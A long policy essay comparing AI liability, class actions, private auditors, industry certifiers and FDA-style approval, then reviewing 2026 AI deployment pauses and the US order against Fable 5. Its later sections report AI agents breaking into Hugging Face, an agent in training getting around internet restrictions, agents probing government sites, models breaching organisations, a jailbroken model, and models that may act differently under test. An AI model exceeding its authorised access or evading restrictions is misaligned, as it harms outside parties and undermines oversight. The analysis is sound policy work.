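- **Several responsible parties.** The criminal, the developer, the phone network and the bank all contributed to the fraud, and each can blame the others.
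- **The economic-loss rule.** Courts generally refuse to compensate people for a purely financial loss caused by negligence, unless they also suffered an injury or damage to property. The families in the chatbot cases avoid this rule because someone died, and Wolf River avoids it because defamation law protects reputation.
- **Misuse by third parties.** A court may decide that the criminal's deliberate act, and not the developer's carelessness, caused the loss. The plaintiff's best answer is that the developer could have foreseen the crime.
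- **Section 230.** This 1996 law protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would protect a social network on which a criminal posted an AI-written scam. It is less likely to protect a developer whose own model composed the text, but courts have not settled the question.

Pollution of public information is harder still to bring to court. If AI-written falsehoods about vaccines fill the web, everyone who searches for medical advice is a little worse off. Nobody can sue for defamation, because the falsehoods are not about anyone in particular, and the US Constitution protects many false statements on public matters. Section 230 shields the sites that host the text. The harm also comes from millions of pages by many authors using many models, so removing one developer's contribution might make no visible difference.

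### Remedies for diffuse harm

The table shows how four possible remedies would apply to the $300 million loss, assuming the law allows each one and the developer knows the outcome in advance.

| What happens | What the developer pays | Would it spend $50 million on prevention? |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer has to sue alone | Nothing | No |
| A class action compensates everyone | $300 million | Yes |
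| A class action pays only those who file a claim, and 5% do | $15 million plus legal fees | Only if the fees exceed $35 million |
| Nine states recover their own residents' losses | About $42 million | No |
| Every customer gets statutory damages of $100 | $10 billion | Yes |
| The government charges a tax equal to the expected harm | $300 million | Yes |

Class actions deter carelessness only if the company has to pay the whole loss, whether or not the victims come forward. Authors in the Anthropic case had good reason to fill in a form for $3,000, but few people would do so for $3. Lawyers also take a share, and in that case the judge awarded them $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested. Victims who believed different scam messages may have too little in common to sue as a class. Many online contracts also make customers give up class actions, a term the US Supreme Court upheld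 in 2011 in a dispute over about $30. Outsiders don't face this obstacle because they never signed such a contract.

State attorneys general can sue without finding willing victims. On 14 October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued in June. A claim about misleading advertising avoids much of the dispute over what caused a particular death. But the nine states have only about 14% of the country's population, and the $42 million in the table is based on that share. Civil penalties could raise that sum considerably.

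Statutory damages make small claims worth bringing, but legislators have to choose the amount and define the violation. If damages were $100 per claim, the developer would pay 33 times the harm. Under Shavell's rule for wrongdoers who sometimes escape liability, that amount is right only if companies are held liable for about 3% of such harms. Polluting public information is also much harder to define than copying a book. The Supreme Court limited this remedy further in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). It held that 6,332 people whom a credit agency had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists could not claim damages in federal court, because the agency had not sent the false information to anyone.

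A tax can work where nobody can prove who the victims are. In the fraud example, the government could base the tax on the 400 extra cases a month without knowing which of the 1,400 total cases were the extra ones. The government would still need good estimates of the increase and each developer's share. A simpler tax on all AI-generated text would avoid those estimates but, like a tax on model size, would charge harmless and harmful uses alike.

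### Whether public agencies do better

Supporters of market governance can reply that public agencies neglect diffuse harms too. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little. A developer that would save $50 million by avoiding a safety rule can afford lobbyists, but a bank customer whom the rule would save $3 is unlikely even to write to a politician.

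Character.AI's history partly supports this. CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* reports that Delaware and other states began investigating the company after a wrongful-death lawsuit in 2024. The authorities therefore followed a private plaintiff whose loss was severe and visible. The October suits against OpenAI also focus on children and physical danger, and many of their claims resemble claims that states had just settled with Meta.

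But Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' complaints also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, which few individuals would sue over. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In the bankruptcy, attorneys general opposed the sale of children's chat records, and the buyer of the app will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. No single family had much reason to pay a lawyer to fight that sale. An official can act for everyone affected by a widely spread harm, though Olson's argument gives little reason to expect officials to do so often.

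### Harms that never reach a court

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the amount of harm. If AI systems defame 10,000 people, 5% of them find out and 2% of those sue, there will be ten lawsuits. There will also be ten if AI systems defame only 100 people but half find out and 20% of those sue. Wolf River learned of the false statements because former customers explained why they had left, and MacIsaac learned of them because the people who cancelled his concert confronted him. But an employer who rejects a job applicant after reading a false AI summary may never tell the applicant about it.

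Filed cases are also unusual, because lawyers prefer severe injuries, sympathetic victims and defendants with money. As a result, the record contains many cases about teenagers who died and few about people who lost a small sum. Some of the allegations may also turn out to be false.

Private settlements remove more of the evidence. CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026) reports that in June 2026 YouTube settled confidentially with a 15-year-old who accused it of harming his mental health, three months after an unprecedented verdict in a similar case. A company that expects to lose has a reason to settle before trial, so the cases that remain may make its products look safer than they are. Settling also prevents a ruling on open questions such as whether a chatbot is a product, so the next family has to argue it again.

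## Private certifiers and public licensing in other industries

A company that settles privately can keep its mistakes out of court, but an auditor or inspector can find them without waiting for a victim to sue. This works only if the auditor reports honestly and somebody acts on the report. Two field experiments in Gujarat, India, tested what makes such checks effective, one with private auditors and the other with government inspectors. Both randomly assigned factories to groups, so any large difference between the groups was probably due to the rules being tested.

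### Two experiments on factory pollution

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, which can fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity. Auditors needed a state certificate and could lose it for filing false reports, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, then roughly $480. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

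The experiment covered 473 factories in the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 of them followed new rules:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

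Near the end of the second year, the researchers compared auditors' reports with independent measurements at both groups of factories.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Factory chose its auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to independent measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors hired by the factories hid about two-thirds of the violations, compared with about one in seven under the new rules. Their false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations when the factory had not chosen them, so the auditors' incentives explain the false reports more than their skill or character does.

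Average pollution at the factories under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre that supported the work, gives the drop as 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was only slightly over it. Honest private auditors reduced pollution because a public body was ready to act on what they found.

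The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped. Because the experiment tested the new rules together, it can't show how well random assignment would have worked alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

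Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any choice. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. An AI developer could also pay for its own audits without compromising them, as long as it could not choose the auditor or make payment depend on the result. Government licensing of auditors would be a weaker safeguard, since Gujarat's auditors had been filing false reports even though the state could revoke their certificates.

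The second experiment tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. It covered 960 factories, of which 481 received extra inspections, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Each of the 481 was guaranteed one inspection at the start of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. Officials could not choose where the extra inspections went.

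The number of inspections more than doubled, but factories complied only slightly more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to poor targeting. When officials chose which factories to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The officials' information was still poor, so better measurements would have helped further.

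In Gujarat, discretion let officials use what they knew to decide where to look. Critics of regulation worry that discretion also lets officials favour friends and punish enemies. The experiment offers little evidence about officials who might use an inspection to punish a government's critics, because it removed only their freedom to decide where to look. Even an AI regulator that could visit every frontier developer would have to choose which models to examine and which dangers to test for, and a fixed checklist might waste much of its effort.

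A later experiment in the city of Surat combined public limits on emissions with a market in pollution permits. All 344 factories had devices that sent live readings of their soot and dust to the regulator, and half of them entered the market. Those factories cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with factories under ordinary rules. The market worked because the devices measured the harm continuously, which nobody can yet do for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

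### Who pays certifiers and who suffers from their mistakes

In Gujarat, polluters hired their own auditors, and the people who breathed the air had no say. Other industries have differed in who pays the certifiers and who is harmed by their mistakes.

| Certifier | Who pays | Who is hurt by a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories (UL) | Fire insurers helped at first, manufacturers later | Mostly buyers and others in the same building |
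| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Car insurers | Drivers, passengers, other road users, and insurers |
| Credit rating agencies before 2008 | Sellers of the bonds they rated | Investors, then the wider economy |
| Boeing engineers acting for the US aviation regulator | Boeing | Passengers and crew |

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that private certifiers stay accurate when their errors endanger someone with influence over them or lose that person money. His first example is UL, whose mark appears on billions of electrical products. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, UL began in 1894 with modest support from two fire insurers' organisations. Insurers wanted accurate tests because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy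 a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt.

UL's record partly supports this. By the late 1990s, over 90% of its revenue came from companies whose products it tested. *UL Drawing Fire on Product-Safety Tests* (1999), a Washington Post investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, found serious failures. UL had never put food in a toaster during its fire tests, although bagels and pastries were starting fires. It had also approved the Omega fire sprinkler without considering how its parts would react to chemicals common in the water supply. More than 15 years later, investigators found that the sprinkler failed 30% of the time. For over two years, UL blamed poor installation and local water, until a federal safety agency accused it of misleading the public.

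Buyers may want safe products but be unable to tell when a test has left something out. A building's owner buys the sprinklers, but everyone inside bears the risk, so the buyer's concern for their own safety is a weaker safeguard. One of UL's most persistent critics still told the newspaper that products with its mark were probably safer than they would be if UL did not exist. Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's to measure how much safer they are.

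The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is arguably more independent. It is funded by American car insurers, who pay many of the claims after a crash. It tests cars and publishes ratings but cannot ban a car. Teoh and Lund (2011), two of the institute's own researchers, studied real crashes in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*. When another vehicle struck the driver's side, drivers of cars with the top rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with the lowest. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight, but part of the difference may exist because careful drivers prefer safer cars.

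Carmakers can improve a safety rating without making the whole car equally safe. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small sport-utility vehicles that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. AI developers could respond to a published test in the same way, by training a model to avoid only the failures the test covers.

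Insurers also have less reason to protect people outside the car. California drivers need only $30,000 of coverage for each person they injure, whereas the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at over $13 million. An insurer therefore loses little when a driver with minimum coverage kills a pedestrian, although many drivers buy more. Weil, who wants insurers to assess AI developers, accepts that they would also have less reason to prevent a catastrophe too large for them to cover.

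### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the financial crisis, the companies that created mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

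House prices fell much further than the agencies had expected, so honest mistakes explain part of this. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses a change from the 1970s to isolate the effect of who pays. Moody's was already charging bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings. In 1974 Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, and its ratings rose until they no longer differed from those of Moody's. The increase was confined to bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the incentive to inflate ratings was strongest.

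Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Duflo and colleagues also cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single agency, where the team that monitored old ratings was more accurate than the team that sold new ones.

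These failures are harder to reconcile with Weil's explanation of UL. Investors lost money on the securities, so they should have demanded accurate ratings. But many could not check the ratings, and some had reason to want generous ones, because financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated debt. A rating that brings a legal advantage can be valuable to both buyer and seller even when it is wrong. The same could happen in AI if a certificate protected developers or their customers from lawsuits.

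In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht also points out that credit rating agencies came under serious scrutiny only after the 2008 crisis. He argues that private AI governance would have the same weakness, since most of its penalties take effect well after deployment. Developers who expect a new model to change history may also care little about a lawsuit years later. Leicht would allow private governance only alongside a state that can intervene before deployment.

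### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of American airliner, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers. These engineers know the aircraft better than government staff do, and the FAA has too few people to do the work itself.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. This contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. The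 committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure from the company.

Customer pressure made this worse. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. Southwest wanted to avoid training costs and Boeing wanted to avoid the discount, so both gained if the FAA treated the aircraft as little different from earlier 737s, while passengers, who had no part in the contract, bore the risk.

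The case also counts against the public regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House committee reported that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when China and many other countries already had.

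The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, and the affair cost Boeing around $20 billion. The prospect of such a large loss had not made the company careful enough. In 2020 Congress kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA power to approve or reject the individual employees who act for it. An agency with a veto may still end up accepting whatever the company tells it if it lacks enough experts of its own.

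### Approval before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the appointed body people most often propose as a model for AI. Its best-known success is keeping thalidomide off the US market. The drug, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe malformations. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. At the time, a drug would go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected within a set period. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, repeatedly asked for more evidence until news of the malformations in Germany ended the company's attempt to sell the drug.

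Kelsey was at first worried about nerve damage and did not know that the drug caused malformations. Her delay protected Americans because women in other countries were already taking the drug, and doctors there discovered what it did. In terms of Gans's model, Americans learned from other people's use. A government that delays an AI model may benefit in the same way if other countries release it first and the harm stays there. It would not get this benefit if the harm crossed borders or if every country waited.

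The company had also given thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans in loosely supervised trials before approval, and the FDA counted 17 affected births. A rule that covered only public sale would have failed to protect some of the victims. A rule that covered only the public release of AI models would leave a similar gap, because developers can use a model internally before releasing it.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's explicit approval. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards, while his model predicted that the earlier rate would have continued without it. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs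 than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. It also fell in countries without the American law, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) showed in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. New drugs per research dollar fell sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. If the American figure would have fallen threefold without the law, then the law at most halved it.

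Peltzman may also have underestimated how many useless drugs were on sale. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. He had inferred a drug's value partly from whether doctors kept prescribing it, which is a poor guide if doctors cannot tell whether the drug works. The replies weaken his estimate of the loss, but they do not show that delay was harmless.

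Evidence from the 1990s suggests that delays in approving drugs cause harm. A 1992 law made drug companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. Deadlines may also create risks. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the paper's data.

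Drug companies now pay fees that cover about two-thirds of the cost of regulating human drugs in the United States. These fees create less of a conflict of interest than those that bond issuers paid to rating agencies, because drug companies cannot take their applications to a more lenient U.S. regulator than the FDA. The industry can still lobby Congress over the agency's deadlines and budget.

### How strict approval should be

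In a standard trial, the FDA accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether one threshold suits every disease. The expected cost of a threshold α is

p · α · A + (1 − p) · β(α) · B

where p is the chance that the drug is useless, A is the harm from approving a useless drug, B is the harm from rejecting a good one, and β(α) is the chance that a good drug fails the test. Raising α lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones.

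Suppose half of all drugs work and a trial with the usual threshold detects 80% of those. Suppose also that for a deadly disease with no treatment, rejecting a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, while for a mild disease, approving a useless drug does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

| Chance of approving a useless drug | Expected cost, deadly disease | Expected cost, mild disease |
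|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| 2.5% | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 1.26 |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used data on deaths and disability instead of these invented figures. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found the best threshold was about 24% to 28%, far more lenient than the FDA's. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lax. The results depend on assumptions about how many candidate drugs work and how well, but they undermine any general claim that the agency is too strict or too permissive.

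The same reasoning would lead an AI regulator to demand different evidence for different dangers. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon resembles a drug for a mild disease, because a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. A tutoring program with no dangerous abilities could face a much lower standard. A general-purpose model is difficult to regulate this way because the same system may both tutor students and help someone make a weapon.

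### Limits of the comparison with AI

Drug trials test a product on a sample of the people who will use it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect is probably below one in 1,000. Even a rate that low can mean many people are harmed if the drug is widely used. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in the *Lancet* that it caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States during that time.

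AI developers can run millions of test conversations, so sample size is a smaller problem for them than for drug developers, but they have more trouble making the sample represent real use. Attackers keep trying new wordings until a model's safeguards fail, and drugs face no comparable adversary. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Drug trials endanger volunteers who agreed to take part, whereas OpenAI's failed test in July 2026 harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be involved.

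Aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations, but their experience can also mislead them. Flight recorder data pointed investigators towards the faulty sensor within weeks of the first 737 MAX crash, but the FAA's long experience with older 737s had encouraged it to treat the MAX as familiar. AI regulators have far fewer accidents to study, and a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

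Auditors can also check pollution more easily than AI safety. In Gujarat a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second evaluator could rerun a test on the same version of an AI model and expose invented results, but the test itself might miss the main danger. Random assignment would help less if only a few organisations had the skills to examine a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex fields, where an auditor needs time to learn about a client.

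Fast review matters more for AI than for medicine. The FDA aims to complete an ordinary review about ten months after accepting an application. If a model loses half its value every six months, as Cochrane estimated, a ten-month wait would cost its developer about 68% of that value, whereas a successful drug can sell for a decade or more. The loss would be smaller if competitors had to wait too, because a model loses much of its value when a better one comes out.

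Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines knew where every aircraft was, and pharmacies could send back their stocks of Vioxx. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it even faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But once the company publishes the model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall every copy. Approval before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models. For hosted models, a regulator could rely more on monitoring and the power to order a shutdown, although even a prompt shutdown would not take back a weapon design that a user had already saved.

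## How AI companies and governments have decided on deployment

Several frontier models have been paused or recalled, or had their launch cancelled. The important facts about each decision are who made it, what they knew, who bore the consequences and how soon outsiders found out. The record is short and mostly from 2026, and most of the facts about companies' behaviour come from the companies themselves.

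### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board whose duty to benefit humanity came before investors' profits. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors kept a seat.

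The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair and concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety had not led to his dismissal. Although the directors were not deciding on a deployment, a board that cannot dismiss a chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors would probably struggle to block a model that those same people wanted to sell. It may also hear about the model too late to stop it. Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

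### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a similar attempt to put people without a financial stake above a company's managers. The trustees can elect or remove a majority of the company's directors but do not run it day to day, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*. Dario Amodei and six other co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special class of shares, so together they can decide any shareholder vote, such as one on selling the company.

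Without a veto, the trustees could stop a launch only by replacing directors and relying on the new ones to overrule management, a slow way to decide on a single model. The founders can act faster through their majority. That majority shields Anthropic from investors who want quicker releases, but it would equally shield the founders if they wanted to rush a release. People outside the company who might be harmed by a bad decision have no vote in either arrangement.

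When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that term survived the share sale, the founders could block such a change but would need other shareholders' votes to make one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Korea Times that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. The trustees have not publicly overruled the company on a model, so nobody knows whether they would do better than OpenAI's board.

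### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But outsiders who had relied on the old promise had no say in the change, and they cannot easily check whether Anthropic has a significant lead.

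OpenAI's first long pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it said it had stopped training its latest models for deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Customers waited only weeks for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September.

A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

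Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because its own researchers raised the problem and the model is not known to have harmed any outsider before they did. OpenAI gave up whatever GPT-6.1 would have earned that autumn, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

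Anthropic's pauses also came after its models had harmed outsiders. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

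Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He has a point if companies already hold back unsafe models by themselves, but Meta chose to disclose this example, and only Meta had assessed the danger.

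### When outsiders learned of the harm

The summer's incidents are a check on how quickly companies notice harm and report it.

| Incident | When it happened | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July, by Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest tests |
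| An AI system gains access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | 10 September, to Australia | 10 to 14 weeks |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, announced it four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. The evaluation group METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its system had attacked another company, although advocates of market governance argue that developers know their own systems best.

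During the weeks when the Australian government did not know about the access, it could not protect or warn users of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Some delay can be justified, because investigators need time to establish what happened, and announcing a weakness before anyone has fixed it could help other attackers. But these are much stronger reasons for temporarily keeping the details from the public than for keeping them from the victim.

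### How much the companies' restraint proves

These events can be read in the companies' favour, as evidence that they cared about more than the next quarter's revenue. They held back products that would have earned money, stopped expensive training and published embarrassing facts, and no law required most of this. OpenAI also let outsiders examine its worst incident.

On the other reading, the companies became careful only when they had to. Most of the pauses followed harm to outsiders or attempts by agents to reach systems they had no permission to use. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), and a senator opened an inquiry in September. Every developer had also seen the government take Fable 5 off the market in an afternoon, and a company that paused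 in August may have been trying to avoid a similar order.

Both readings fit most of the facts. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the first, since OpenAI acted on internal tests. But the company had just had two months of incidents and investigations, so the case is weak evidence of what it would have done without them.

The number of pauses is also a poor measure of caution. Suppose one developer builds four dangerous models and holds back three, while another builds 30 and also holds back three. Each can announce three pauses, although the first held back 75% of its dangerous models and the second 10%. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how dangerous the released models were. Companies decide which tests to run and which results to publish, so this is the information outsiders are least likely to have.

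### Why the US government stopped Fable 5

The Fable 5 order is the clearest case of a public body overruling a developer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, criticised the order the next day.

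Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch and told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

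The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day with its 90-minute deadline. Anthropic says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

In the letter, which Bloomberg obtained, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile country's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed controls, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,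 so it cut off access for everyone.

Officials and reporters have since given reasons that the letter did not. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's side replied that officials had given it almost no time and no details. A source close to the company told Axios that it had also notified the government of the planned launch several times and heard no objection.

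Officials had worried for longer that China might gain access to the models or copy them. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier version of Mythos. It later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. The jailbreak therefore probably set off an order that some security officials already wanted.

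Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also have influenced the order. Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). But he had accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. Because the order came without published reasons, such suspicions are hard to dispel, even if they are wrong.

### Whether the order reduced the danger

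Anthropic later had other models attempt what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask. Anthropic stood to benefit from these test results, and it had chosen to show Moussouris the report.

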